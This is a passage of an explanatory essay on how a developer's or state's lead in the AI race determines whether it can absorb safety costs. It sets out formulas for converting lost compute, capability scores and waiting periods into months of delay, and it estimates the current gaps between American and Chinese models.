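# How a developer's or state's position in the AI race changes what a safety cost means

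## Why the same safety cost can be affordable for one developer and not for another

Companies and states compete to build the most capable artificial intelligence, and most of what makes an AI system safer uses up something that the competition also needs. A safety cost is whatever a developer gives up in money, computing power (compute), capability or time to make its AI safer. A company that tests a model for an extra two months before release pays in time. One that moves part of its chips from training a bigger model to safety research pays in compute. A company can also choose a design whose inner workings people can inspect, although a more opaque design would do better at most tasks, and then it pays in capability. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, wrote in September 2026 that "interventions like safety cases and monitoring have significant costs", in a post that The Times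 of Israel's *The problem with slowing down AI* quotes. (A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough to use.)

Whether a developer can accept a safety cost depends on its lead as well as on the size of the cost. A two-month delay matters little to a developer that leads its nearest rival by a year, but a developer that leads by three weeks may lose first place because of it.

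### The alignment tax

Researchers often call a safety cost an alignment tax or a safety tax. Alignment is the work of getting an AI system to do what its designers intend. *Pop culture alignment research and taxes* describes the tax as the additional cost of making a system safe, which can take the form of delay, expense or lower performance. The earliest use in Wiktionary's entry *alignment tax* comes from an August 2019 talk by the computer scientist Paul Christiano, who credited the idea to the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky. Yudkowsky had argued in a February 2017 essay, listed in the Effective Altruism Forum's entry *Alignment tax*, that aligning an advanced AI adds a good deal of development time.

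*Alignment tax*, an entry on the forum LessWrong, describes two extremes. With no tax, an aligned system performs as well as an unaligned one, so nobody has a reason to deploy the unaligned version. With the maximum tax, alignment makes the system useless, so the choice is between an unaligned AI and none. The real tax is probably somewhere in between, according to the entry. It also cites two ways Christiano gives of dealing with the tax: developers can become willing to accept it, or researchers can reduce it. A developer's position in the race mostly affects its willingness to accept the tax.

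*Distinguishing three alignment taxes*, by Jan Leike, who worked on alignment at OpenAI when ChatGPT was new, describes three ways alignment can burden a developer. The performance tax is the capability a model loses through alignment, compared with an unaligned version of itself. Leike proposed measuring it by the extra computation the aligned model needs to make up the loss. If the model must write two answers to every question and keep the better one, the tax is 100%. The development tax is the effort and expense of the alignment work, which includes researchers' time, compute, and pay for the people who rate the model's answers. For InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI trained to follow instructions, Leike's rough guess was 5 to 20% of GPT-3's own development cost. The time-to-deployment tax is the wait between a raw trained model and one aligned well enough to release. It was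 about nine months for GPT-3, but by the time Leike wrote, OpenAI could produce a fairly good model within three months by reusing data and code. He did not expect the saving to last, since more capable models will at some point need different techniques.

A safety cost can also be negative. In OpenAI's comparisons, people preferred answers from an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those from the raw GPT-3 with 175 billion. Anyone judging a safety measure should therefore check whether it has a cost before asking who can bear it.

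How much a safety cost matters to a developer depends on the competition it faces. Leike thought that even a 10% performance tax might be prohibitive in a competitive market, because customers of language models can easily switch suppliers. He pointed to OpenAI's image generator DALL·E 2, which launched with more conservative restrictions than its competitors Stable Diffusion and Midjourney and saw less adoption, though he granted that the products differed in other ways too. The same tax may hardly matter for an AI system that does alignment research inside a laboratory, because it has no customers to lose. Leike could imagine accepting a tenfold or even hundredfold performance tax for that use. Delay would matter more, because alignment research is of little use if it arrives after the dangerous capability.

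AI Impacts' *Three kinds of competitiveness* uses a similar scheme, rating safety methods on performance, cost and date. It rates value learning (training advanced AI systems to hold human values) as very good on performance and fairly good on cost, but poor on date because the method is probably harder to get right and so slower to get working. A developer with time to spare could adopt such a method, but one with a rival a few weeks behind might have to pass it up.

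### Frontier, gap and margin

Leike's market argument starts from the assumption that every company has a raw model of about the same capability. In practice, developers are rarely this evenly matched, so we need a few more terms to describe the gaps between them.

The frontier is the highest capability that any developer has reached by a given date. The gap between two developers, called the leader's lead or the follower's lag, is the number of months the follower needs to reach the leader's current capability. Measuring the gap in months makes it easy to compare with a safety measure's frontier delay, which is how much later the developer reaches a given capability because of the measure. If a measure uses compute or reduces performance, that effect has to be converted into months of delay, and even a pause of known length does not always set a developer back by the same amount.

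The length of a delay depends on what the developer would otherwise have done, which outsiders seldom know. In November 2026 Anthropic, the developer of Claude, announced that it had put off pretraining its next model by at least six weeks. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from a very large body of data. Anthropic wanted time to improve the model's alignment and the security around its weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* objects that nobody outside the company ever saw the original November date. It still accepts that Anthropic postponed something, because the company had already disclosed a delay of more than a month in its share prospectus, where a false statement carries legal risk. A commenter on StanislavKrym (2026), *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, suggested that Anthropic might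 have just finished pretraining other models and would spend the six weeks on the later stages of their training anyway. In that case the real delay to its frontier models would be well under six weeks.

With both quantities in months, the comparison is a subtraction:

margin = gap − frontier delay

The margin is what remains of a developer's lead over its follower after a safety measure has delayed the developer. If the margin is positive, the developer is still ahead. If it is zero, the follower has caught up, and if it is negative, the follower has overtaken it. A close follower is a developer whose gap to the one ahead or behind is about as small as the safety cost, so whether a developer counts as one depends on the measure. A developer that trails by six weeks is a close follower when the measure causes a delay of a month or two, but not when the delay is two days.

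*I take responsibility* (Constantin, 2026) reported that Anthropic first had its Mythos-class models in February 2026 but did not make them generally available until June, when stronger safeguards against their use in cyberattacks were ready. Until then, only a small group of partners in cyber defence could use them outside Anthropic. Dario Amodei, the company's chief executive, publicly gave a rough estimate of how the delay affected its lead, saying that "we likely sacrificed a significant chunk of a several-month model lead." This is the company's own estimate, and it doesn't specify how large the chunk was. Because Anthropic itself had the models from February, the delay may have set it back less in capability than in the market.

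Safety planners also treat a lead over competitors as time to spend on safety work. Greenblatt (2025), in *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk*, sorts plans by political will and the lead time that comes with it. At one end, strong international cooperation gives developers ten years for that work. Near the other, a small team inside a company has to manage with whatever compute it can get. These are scenarios, not measurements of anyone's current position.

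### Three developers and a two-month measure

Suppose developer A leads B by one month and C by seven, so B leads C by six. A safety measure causes two months of frontier delay for any developer that adopts it, and nobody changes speed in response. Without the measure, A would reach some capability today, B would reach it in month one, and C in month seven.

If only A accepts the safety delay, it arrives in month two. B overtakes it by arriving in month one, while C remains five months behind A.

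If only B accepts the safety delay, it arrives in month three, three months behind A and four ahead of C. B is still second, but its gap to A has tripled.

If C alone pays, it arrives in month nine, nine months behind A and eight behind B. C was third and is still third.

| Who pays two months | A and B | A and C | B and C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | A ahead by 1 | A ahead by 7 | B ahead by 6 |
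| A alone | B ahead by 1 | A ahead by 5 | B ahead by 6 |
| B alone | A ahead by 3 | A ahead by 7 | B ahead by 4 |
| C alone | A ahead by 1 | A ahead by 9 | B ahead by 8 |

In every row, the new gap equals the old gap plus the follower's delay minus the leader's delay. If both are delayed equally, the gap doesn't change. This is why Leike limited his warning about competitive markets to cases where nobody enforces the same standards on all companies. In those cases, he wrote, companies cannot bear significant alignment taxes.

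In the example, A is the leader, yet it is the only one of the three developers that loses a place by taking on the safety cost. B is close enough to overtake it, and A's long lead over C doesn't prevent that. Being the leader is therefore a poor guide to whether a developer can absorb a safety cost. A leader with a close follower has less room to do so than a developer in the middle of the field whose nearest follower is far behind.

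B's position is harder to judge because it has one rival ahead and another behind. If B mainly wants to stay ahead of C, it can adopt the measure and still lead C by four months. If it hopes to overtake A, a two-month delay is a serious setback. An outsider can't judge whether the delay is acceptable to B without knowing which goal B cares about. The same is true of nearly every real developer, because nearly all have rivals both ahead and behind. C looks safe only because the example stops at three developers. A fourth developer two weeks behind C would leave it as exposed as A.

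"Affordable" here describes only whether a developer can keep its place in the race, not whether the safety measure is worthwhile. A measure that loses A its lead may still be justified if it prevents a disaster, and one that leaves a comfortable margin may waste two months. Altman made the first kind of judgement when he called pacing, the deliberate slowing of frontier capability so that safety work can keep up, "well worth this cost".

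### Companies and states

Developers and governments make the comparison in two contests at once. Companies compete with one another for customers, investors and staff. Anthropic warned investors in its prospectus, as quoted by Tech Trenches, that safety measures "could slow our capability gains relative to competitors". States compete for power and security. *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), a collection commissioned by the University of Pennsylvania's Perry World House and the research institute RAND, predicts in its introduction that the race between the leading AI powers, above all the United States and China, will intensify. Companies also refer to this contest between states when they argue their case. In an essay setting out two scenarios for 2028, Anthropic argues that democracies must lead in AI and should avoid making it easier for China's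 Communist Party to catch up.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) distinguished commercial advantage from the lead of the United States, claiming that coordinated pacing would sacrifice neither. He made the same distinction when discussing the six-week delay in November. In the passage that StanislavKrym reproduces, Amodei called the delay "very substantial" and compared it with the gap between American companies and, in brackets, with the gap between those companies and Chinese models.

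The same delay can affect a company's position and its state's position differently, because a state's position depends on its best developer. If A and B are in one country and C is in another, the first country leads by seven months. If only A adopts the two-month measure, it loses first place among the companies, but the national lead shrinks only to six months because B is now the country's leading developer. If only B adopts it, the national lead doesn't change. If a law requires both to adopt it, A stays one month ahead of B, but the national lead falls to five months. A voluntary measure can therefore be ruinous for a company while barely affecting its country's lead, whereas a national rule preserves the ranking of the companies it covers but reduces the country's lead by the full delay. C is last among the companies but first in its own country, so unless another developer there is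 close behind, every month C loses also sets its state back a month.

This assumes that a country's standing depends only on its best model. States also care about how many chips they have and how widely their firms and armed forces use AI. Anthropic calls compute the most important ingredient of frontier models and says democracies have a substantial lead in it, but a lead in chips does not translate directly into a lead measured in months.

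The gap between two developers is hard to measure, and different measures can give different answers. The gap also changes when the leader slows down, because a leader's progress helps its followers advance. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, concedes that being ahead "also accelerates the field". Position may also matter less than the idea of a race suggests. Amodei thinks a company that is not in first place can still raise safety standards across the industry by example, though with less influence.

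## How to convert a safety cost into months of delay

Most safety costs don't come in months. Before we can subtract a loss of compute or capability from a lead, we have to work out how long the developer would normally take to make it up:

frontier delay = capability lost ÷ capability normally gained per month

The rate of progress is the less certain input to this calculation. A developer can often measure its loss fairly well, but estimates of the rate differ by a factor of two, and the rate changes over time.

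### Compute

For compute, a usable rate comes from a comparison between the United States and China by the Institute for Progress (IFP), an American think tank. The newsletter ChinaTalk reports the result: the top American laboratories have about 16 times as much AI compute as the Chinese ones, even counting what the Chinese ones rent abroad. Judging by how capabilities have risen with compute in the past, that advantage alone should produce a lead of about 13 months. Sixteen is four doublings, so each doubling is worth 13 ÷ 4 = 3.25 months. This division is our arithmetic, not the institute's. Losing half one's compute costs the same 3.25 months, and for any other loss the formula is:

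delay in months = 3.25 × log₂(compute before ÷ compute after)

The logarithm is the number of doublings between the two amounts. A developer that gives up 25% of its compute keeps 75%, so the ratio is 1 ÷ 0.75, or 1.33, which is 0.415 of a doubling. The delay is therefore 0.415 × 3.25 months, which is about 1.35 months, or just under six weeks.

Giving up half its compute delays a developer by 3.25 months, giving up three quarters by 6.5 months, and giving up 90% by 10.8 months. ChinaTalk explains that each step up in capability takes a multiple of the compute that the last one took, so American laboratories could give up a large share of their chips and lose less ground than that share suggests.

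The same rate fits a comparison in 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips*, which likens closing half of the 13-month gap to giving Chinese companies four times as many chips. Four times as many chips is two doublings, which equals 6.5 months at the rate above, or half of the gap. Both accounts draw on the same institute's work, so the match isn't independent confirmation.

A better check starts from the growth of the whole field. Models improve because developers use more compute and because better algorithms get more out of each unit of it. Researchers multiply the two to get effective compute. A developer that loses half its compute is back where it was once its effective compute has doubled, so:

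months per doubling = 12 ÷ log₂(yearly growth of effective compute)

Suppose, using round numbers for illustration, that training compute grows fourfold and algorithms become three times as efficient each year. Effective compute then grows twelvefold a year and doubles about every 3.35 months. This is close to the 3.25 months from the national comparison, which implies about thirteenfold growth a year.

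If growth slows, each lost chip causes a longer delay. If compute grows only twofold a year and algorithmic efficiency still grows threefold, together they double every 4.6 months, and the 25% cut causes a delay of 1.9 months instead of 1.35. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* gives two reasons to expect a slowdown. Investors are unsure of their returns, so they will probably expand in steps, and larger projects take longer to go from plan to finished product.

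Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* assumes more months per doubling of compute. It equates a tenfold compute advantage with a lead of one to two years, or 3.6 to 7.2 months per doubling. At that rate, the 25% cut causes a delay of 1.5 to 3 months. The post doesn't derive its figure, so the earlier, lower figure seems the better starting point, but a cautious planner would check whether a decision still holds at the higher one.

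The largest error is likely to come from misjudging which compute the developer gives up. Suppose a company uses half its chips to serve customers and half for research and training, and a safety programme takes 10% of all its chips. If they all come from research and training, that half shrinks by a fifth and the delay is about one month, whereas if they all come from serving customers, the company loses revenue but its research continues at the same pace. Safety research can also reduce the delay by producing methods that improve capabilities. *How to pace the US frontier*, a set of proposals from the AI forecasting group AI Futures Project, assumes in its modelling that safety research on 25% of a company's compute helps capabilities as much as another 5% spent on them directly. If this benefit offset a fifth of the 25% cut, the delay would fall from 1.35 months to about one.

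### Scores on a capability index

Some safety measures leave the chips alone and make the model itself less capable. A developer might train a model to reason in a form that people can read, for example, and find that it solves fewer problems. The Epoch Capabilities Index turns a model's results on many tests into a single score, and the best score has risen by about 15 points a year since 2024. So:

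delay in months = 12 × points lost ÷ 15

A 3-point penalty is then worth 2.4 months. At 14 points a year, Epoch's more recent figure for the trend, it would be 2.6.

But a 3-point penalty is hard to detect. Epoch AI puts OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro at 152.0, with a confidence interval from 148.8 to 157.2. That interval is 8.4 points wide, nearly seven months of progress at the usual pace. An outsider who compares one company's safer model with another company's less restricted one can't tell a penalty that small from noise. The developer can measure it more precisely by giving the same tests to two versions of its own model, with and without the safety measure, because many of the errors then affect both versions alike and cancel out.

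A lower score may also overstate the loss. If a company trains the public version of a model to refuse requests for help with cyberattacks, that version will fail cybersecurity tests it could otherwise pass. But the company may still use the unrestricted version in its research, so its progress towards the next model may not have slowed at all, even though its customers have lost some capability.

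### Length of task

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures capability by the length of task a model can complete half the time. It defines length as the time a skilled person would need. Because this length has grown exponentially, the conversion has the same form as the one for compute:

delay in months = doubling time × log₂(length before ÷ length after)

If the length doubles every four months, a safety measure that halves it amounts to a delay of four months, and one that shortens it by 20% amounts to a delay of about 1.3 months.

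Recent estimates of the doubling time vary widely. Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* reports a September 2026 analysis of METR's data by Mozilla, the nonprofit behind Firefox and an advocate of open models. Mozilla found a doubling time of 5.5 months for closed models, which companies keep on their own servers, and 3.9 months for open ones, which anyone can download. Fist, Khan and colleagues, in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, give seven months for software development and five for cybersecurity. Halving the task length therefore means a delay of about four to seven months, depending on the estimate. The conversion should use the rate for the developer and kind of work in question, since a single average hides most of this spread.

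A delay can also be measured by looking back or looking forward. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* makes this distinction for gaps between countries. One can ask how long ago the leader was where the follower is now, or how long the follower will need to reach the leader's present level. Conversions like these use past growth, so they answer the backward-looking question. But a developer at the frontier has to make up its loss in the future, and if progress speeds up, it will do so sooner than past growth suggests. If the doubling time fell from four months to two, halving the task length would delay the developer by two months instead of four.

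At the central rates above, one month of frontier delay corresponds to losing about 19% of compute, 1.25 index points or 16% of task length. These are often three measures of the same loss. For example, a developer that trains with 25% less compute should also expect a score about 1.7 points lower, and adding the two delays would count the loss twice.

### Level costs and speed costs

So far we have assumed that the loss happens once. This is a level cost, which sets a developer back by a fixed number of months, after which it moves as fast as before. A speed cost slows the developer for as long as the safety measure is in place, so the setback keeps growing. Stopping all research for two weeks to improve security is a level cost. A permanent rule that people must review every change AI systems make to the training code is a speed cost if the reviews slow research.

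When a safety cost slows a developer down, the delay in months is the share of speed lost multiplied by the number of months the slowdown has lasted. Suppose a leader and a follower used to advance at the same pace, and the leader now runs 20% slower. The follower gains 0.2 months on the leader each month. If the follower keeps its pace, a seven-month lead, the average lead of American over Chinese models in Epoch AI's comparison, lasts 7 ÷ 0.2 = 35 months, and a one-month lead lasts five months.

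| Leader's slowdown | A one-month lead lasts | A seven-month lead lasts |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10 months | 70 months |
| 20% | 5 months | 35 months |
| 50% | 2 months | 14 months |

Which kind of cost is worse depends on the developer's position and on how long the measure will last. A two-month level cost and a 10% slowdown cause the same delay after 20 months, and before then the slowdown causes less. A leader only one month ahead would lose first place at once by accepting the two-month cost, but could run 10% slower for most of a year and stay in front. A leader with a long lead and a measure it expects to keep for many years should prefer the level cost, because the delay doesn't grow over time.

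It isn't always obvious which kind a compute cost is. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) uses a simple model in which task length depends on compute and algorithms, and improving algorithms takes experiments that also need compute. In this model, the growth rate of task length is proportional to the growth rate of compute, so halving compute growth is a heavy speed cost. A doubling of task length that used to take four months takes eight, and a year of work yields six months of progress at the old rate.

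If a developer instead gives up a fixed share of its compute, such as a quarter of its chips, and then adds new chips at the old rate, its compute grows as fast as before from a lower starting point. The model implies that its progress should eventually return to its old speed, so this is a level cost even though the developer never gets the quarter back. The setback may still exceed the 1.35 months from the simple conversion while the developer's algorithms improve more slowly because it can run fewer experiments.

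The paper calls its assumption about algorithms contestable. The assumption excludes a software-only singularity, in which AI systems improve their own algorithms ever faster without more chips. If one occurred, slower growth in compute might slow progress much less.

### Why calendar time can mislead

Even a delay announced in weeks needs converting, because its effect on the frontier depends on what the rest of the company does in the meantime.

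Delaying a release causes almost no direct delay at the frontier, because the company's own researchers can already use the model while most customers wait, as with Anthropic's Mythos-class models. ChinaTalk doesn't count such holds as pacing, since they don't slow the growth of capabilities. A delayed release may slow the frontier indirectly, because a company that sells less has less to spend on chips, but that is a cost in money and must be converted into months separately.

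Postponing a training run affects the frontier more directly, but may still delay it very little. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) used the AI Futures Project's model of AI progress to estimate the effect of delaying one pretraining run by six weeks, as Anthropic had announced. The median estimate was that dangerous capabilities would arrive two to three days later, or about 6% of the six-week delay. Lifland thinks the model slightly underestimates the effect.

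While the training run waits, researchers can keep testing algorithms and preparing data, and the chips reserved for the run can do other work. The run can then use what the researchers have learned. The model may arrive nearly six weeks late, but it may also be better than the one the company would have trained without the delay, and later models may hardly be late at all.

One measure can therefore have several frontier delays, depending on the capability. The delay may be most of the six weeks for the next model, but only a few days for capabilities that lie years ahead. A developer whose rival is three weeks behind has reason to worry about the delay to its next model, because the rival could take its customers in that time. A government worried about who first builds a very dangerous system should look at the delay to those later capabilities.

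Longer restrictions can also lose part of their effect after they end. According to AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang*, a limit on the compute developers may use for training leads to rapid progress later only if developers can largely catch up to where they would have been, and the limit either ends suddenly or is evaded. A company could start a much larger run the day after the restriction ended if it had kept buying chips, but would stay behind if it had cancelled its orders. To estimate the delay from such a policy, one therefore needs to know what developers can build up while it lasts.

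### Waiting periods

Calendar time can also understate a delay. Lifland estimates that a two-week waiting period, during which a developer may not use a new, more capable model to build its successors, sets the developer back far more than a six-week postponement. This assumes that the developer keeps to the waiting period throughout takeoff, when AI systems increasingly speed up their own development.

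The estimates cover delays to two milestones. The first is a Superhuman AI Researcher, an AI as good at AI research as the best people, which would fully automate that research. The second is a Top-Expert-Dominating AI, which could automate nearly all white-collar jobs. A 14-day waiting period, which Anthropic has committed to try as an experiment, would delay the first by a median of about two weeks and the second by about four weeks. With a waiting period of 60 to 90 days, the median delays are about two months for the first and about 3.5 to 5 months for the second.

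The difference arises because the wait repeats with each generation of models. Suppose each generation needs two months to build the next one, but has to wait half a month before it may start. Four generations then take ten months instead of eight, so a two-week rule causes a two-month delay. This exaggerates the effect by assuming that nobody works during the wait. In practice, people and older models carry on, so each wait loses only the extra progress that the newest model would have made. That loss is small when a two-week-old model is nearly as good as the latest one, and large when models improve quickly. The second milestone is delayed more than the first because it comes after more rounds of AI building AI, each with its own wait.

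These numbers depend heavily on their assumptions. For the 60-to-90-day period, Lifland assumed that the rule began in January 2027 and covered every incremental improvement to a model, and he calls this generous. Amodei's proposal covers only models with significantly greater capabilities. If developers could start using each small upgrade immediately, much of the delay would disappear. Lifland also describes the two longer delays as highly uncertain, since they are medians of wide distributions. They come from a model that centers on the automation of AI research, which has not happened yet, so nobody can check them against a past case.

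The estimated delay depends most on how fast takeoff is expected to be. The AI Futures Project's earlier proposals include a stricter rule that would let companies do AI research only with models at least nine months old. The group expects this rule to have a larger effect if takeoff is fast. Someone who doubts that AI will soon speed up its own development should therefore expect a smaller delay from any waiting period, and can accept the rule more easily.

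The proposals also compare the nine-month rule with limits on the share of compute that companies spend on capabilities. The nine-month rule permits faster progress at lower capability levels and slows it more at higher ones. A constant limit on the compute share adds most of its delay early, at relatively low capability levels. Two measures with the same total delay could therefore leave a leader exposed at different times. A close follower might overtake it early under the compute limit, but only late in takeoff under the nine-month rule.

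If a leader one month ahead adopts the 14-day period alone, the medians imply that it loses about half its lead by the first milestone and nearly all of it by the second. This assumes that the leader's actions don't affect the follower.

### Conversion table and common errors

The table lists the conversions. The figures for postponed runs and waiting periods are Lifland's, and the other examples are calculated from the rates above.

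| Safety cost | Conversion to months | Example | Main source of error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute | 3.25 × log₂(before ÷ after) | 25% less: about 1.35 months | Whether the chips come from research or from serving customers |
| Index points | 12 × points lost ÷ 15 | 3 points: 2.4 months | Uncertainty in the scores |
| Task length | 4 × log₂(before ÷ after) | Half the length: 4 months | Doubling time, which may be as long as 7 months |
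| Research speed | Share lost × months in force | 20% for 35 months: 7 months | Follower may change its pace |
| One postponed pretraining run | Needs a model | 6 weeks: 2–3 days for dangerous capabilities | The next model may slip by much more |
| Waiting period | Needs a model | 14 days: about 2 and 4 weeks; 60–90 days: about 2 and 3.5–5 months | Speed of takeoff and which models the rule covers |
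| Later public release | Near zero for the frontier | 6 months: customers wait, research continues | Lost revenue may reduce later compute |
| Money | Convert the compute it would have bought | 1% of a training budget: about a day and a half | Whether more money could have bought more chips |

An expensive safety measure may cause little delay, though people often count money spent as time lost. Astral Codex Ten estimates that a company might spend $25 million on tests for dangerous capabilities, while a model such as GPT-6 might cost $25 billion or more to train. The tests would then cost at most a thousandth of the training budget. Spending that money on compute for the run instead would save about three and a half hours, at 3.25 months per doubling of compute. The company may not even be able to buy the extra compute. 80,000 Hours reports that Amazon, one of the largest cloud providers,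 expects to have too little compute to meet its customers' demand this year and next. When chips are scarce, a company can spend cash on safety staff without giving up any compute, but chips it assigns to safety work may be hard to replace.

The opposite mistake is to count a delay as money spent. People at AI laboratories told Astral Codex Ten that most of the burden of safety rules comes from complexity, staff and delay, and suggested 1% of training costs as an overall figure. The blog adds another 1% for possible future rules and concludes that a tenfold American advantage over China would shrink to about 9.8-fold. At the rates discussed above, that is a loss of three to six days. But a percentage of the budget doesn't show whether a safety rule will stop other work. If a test holds up all work on the next model for two weeks, the developer loses two weeks, whatever the test costs.

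If a 16-fold compute advantage is worth 13 months of lead, giving up half the compute gives up a quarter of that lead, because it removes one of four doublings. Treating lead time as proportional to compute would overstate the loss as half the lead.

Adding up the lengths of several safety measures can also overstate the delay they cause. If one team at a company spends four weeks testing a model while another spends the same four weeks improving security, the two measures together take four weeks, not eight. They delay the next model only if its developers have to wait for them. A six-week safety review causes no delay if it ends before the chips for the next training run arrive, while a three-day review that everyone is waiting for causes a three-day delay.

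## How to measure the gap between competitors

Outsiders can estimate the gap between two developers from test scores and release dates, though they can't observe it directly. They can take a measure of capability on which both developers have scores and find the date when the leader first reached the follower's present score. The estimated gap is the number of months since then.

A broad measure is more reliable than a single test, because a developer can be unusually good or bad at one kind of task. The examples below mostly use the Epoch Capabilities Index, which Epoch AI computes from more than 50 benchmarks.

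### A worked example

The Chinese company Moonshot released its model Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026. In Epoch AI's data from September 2026, K3 scores 157.3. The first American model to score at least that much was OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Pro, which came out on 5 March and scores 158.6. The two releases are 133 days apart, so K3 was 4.4 months behind the American frontier at release.

That figure is uncertain because the 90% confidence interval for K3's score runs from 154.7 to 159.7. American developers passed the bottom of that interval on 11 December 2025 and the top on 23 April 2026, so the gap could be anywhere from 2.8 to 7.1 months. This range doesn't account for errors in the American scores.

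The gap also depends on the day it is measured. On 15 July the best Chinese model was Alibaba's Qwen3.7-Max, whose score American developers had passed in December, so China was 7.1 months behind. The release of K3 immediately cut the gap to 4.4 months. By 1 September no Chinese model had beaten K3, and the gap had grown to 5.9 months. A follower looks closest to the leader on the day it releases a new best model. Epoch AI avoids this problem in its comparison of the two countries by averaging the gap over every day.

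When the top score goes unbeaten for a long time, the measured gap also depends on which date the count starts from. GPT-4 held the top score from its release in March 2023 until 29 February 2024. A developer that matched it in May 2024 was 14 months behind GPT-4's release, but only two or three months behind the day another model beat it. Epoch AI counts from the last day on which the leader had nothing better, and treats scores within one point of each other as equal. For K3, both methods start from 5 March.

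### Why points and months can disagree

Measuring the gap between competitors takes dates as well as scores, because the gap in points and the gap in months can move in opposite directions. When Moonshot released Kimi K2.5 on 27 January 2026, the best Chinese score was 6.9 points below the best American one, and China was 5.7 months behind. When the Chinese company Z.ai released GLM-5.1 on 7 April, the gap in points had grown to 7.7, but the gap in time had shrunk to 4.6 months.

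This happened because the American frontier had sped up. It gained 3.5 points in the ten weeks between those releases, compared with about 2.7 at its usual pace. When the leader improves faster, a lead of the same number of months is a larger gap in points.

The effect is larger over longer periods. Epoch AI finds that the best score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, when reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, first appeared. Before then it rose by 6 points a year. (Its earlier analysis dated the acceleration to April 2024 and estimated it at 90%.) A 7-point gap therefore represents 14 months of progress at the old pace but six at the new one. If a follower cuts its lag from 12 months to eight while the leader accelerates from the old pace to the new, the follower's deficit still grows from 6 points to 9.3.

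Only the gap in months can be compared with a frontier delay, but the gap in points is still worth tracking because it changes sooner. If a leader gains ten points overnight, the gap in months doesn't change that day, because it measures how long ago the leader passed the follower's current score. The gain widens the gap in months only later, if the follower takes longer than usual to match it.

### Current estimates

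The two strongest American companies are very close. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro took the top score on 23 April 2026, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 passed it 47 days later. In August, the best models from the other American companies trailed the frontier by 5.3 months (Google), 5.9 months (Meta) and 6.2 months (xAI), calculated from Epoch AI's scores. Kimi K3 scored slightly higher than all three. Google's figure may exaggerate its lag, because its best model in the data is from Flash, its line of smaller, faster models.

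Most estimates of the gap between the United States and China are near Epoch AI's average of seven months for 2023 to the end of 2025. The gap ranged from four to 14 months in that period and was widest just before a Chinese model first passed GPT-4 in May 2024. 80,000 Hours gives six and a half months across dozens of tests. ChinaTalk settled on six to seven months in December 2026, but it started from Epoch AI's average, so the two estimates shouldn't count as separate evidence.

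The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) provides a better check because it runs its own tests. Its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found that this model, released in June 2026, was about as capable overall as OpenAI's GPT-5.2 from December 2025, a gap of six months.

In November 2026, Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* forecast that the gap could widen to as much as nine months if Chinese companies lost access to rented chips and could no longer learn as much from American models' outputs. The same article cites an Epoch AI estimate of six to seven months between Z.ai's GLM 5.3 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, which is no wider than the usual figure.

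Open-weight models trailed closed ones by an average of four months between January and May 2026, compared with three months in the period up to October 2025, according to Epoch AI. These figures depend on a lenient definition of catching up. Epoch AI recalculates the index many times from random resamples of the test results, and counts an open model as level with a closed one if it comes out ahead in at least 5% of them. If the open model must score higher outright, the gap is six months. The stricter figure fits better with the average difference of 8 points, which takes almost seven months to gain at the current pace. Since nearly all leading Chinese models are open-weight and the best American ones are closed, the gap between open and closed models is largely the gap between China and the United States measured a second time.

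| Comparison | Gap | Date | Measure | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic passing OpenAI's top score | 47 days | April–June 2026 | Epoch index | Epoch AI |
| Google, Meta and xAI behind the frontier | 5.3, 5.9 and 6.2 months | August 2026 | Epoch index | Epoch AI |
| China behind the US | 7 months on average, range 4–14 | 2023–2025 | Epoch index, every day | Epoch AI |
| Kimi K3 behind the US | 4.4 months, range 2.8–7.1 | July 2026 | Epoch index, release day | Epoch AI |
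| GLM-5.2 behind the US, overall | About 6 months | June 2026 | Government tests | CAISI |
| GLM-5.2 behind the US, cyber | About 4 months | June 2026 | Government tests | CAISI |
| China behind the US | 6.5 months | Late 2026 | Dozens of tests | 80,000 Hours |
| China behind the US | Up to 9 months (forecast) | November 2026 | Press estimate | Tom's Hardware |
| China behind the US | 6–7 months, plus 2 for unreleased models | December 2026 | Review of estimates | ChinaTalk |
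| Open-weight behind closed | 4 months, or 6 by the strict rule | January–May 2026 | Epoch index, every day | Epoch AI |
| Open-weight behind the frontier | 3–6 months | September 2026 | Mozilla's estimate | Tom's Hardware |

### Models that companies keep to themselves

All the measured gaps in the table rely on release dates, and a company may use a model for months before releasing it. ChinaTalk's author adds two months to the American lead for this reason. Anthropic and OpenAI often keep their most capable models inside the company for months, while there is some evidence that Chinese developers rush theirs out. The two months are a personal estimate, but the correction has a simple form:

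true gap = gap between releases + leader's holding time − follower's holding time

If the leader holds its model for three months before release and the follower holds its own for one, the true gap is two months longer than the gap between their public releases. Followers don't always release quickly, though. Z.ai delayed publishing the weights of GLM-5.3 because of cybersecurity risk, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*.

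Correcting for withheld models can change which of two close competitors is ahead. OpenAI had the top public score from December 2025 to June 2026, but Anthropic withheld its Mythos-class models for about four months of that period, far longer than the 47 days between the two companies' releases. Nobody could tell from public scores alone which company was ahead that spring.

Comparing only public models can understate the gap between competitors. In CAISI's results on a test of building working attacks from known software flaws, GLM-5.2 earned 21% of the available points and GPT-5.5, the better of the two public American models tested, earned 41%. Anthropic's Mythos Preview, which was not public, earned 57%. Anyone who compared GLM-5.2 only with public models would have seen a gap of 20 percentage points instead of 36.

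### Tests that followers train towards

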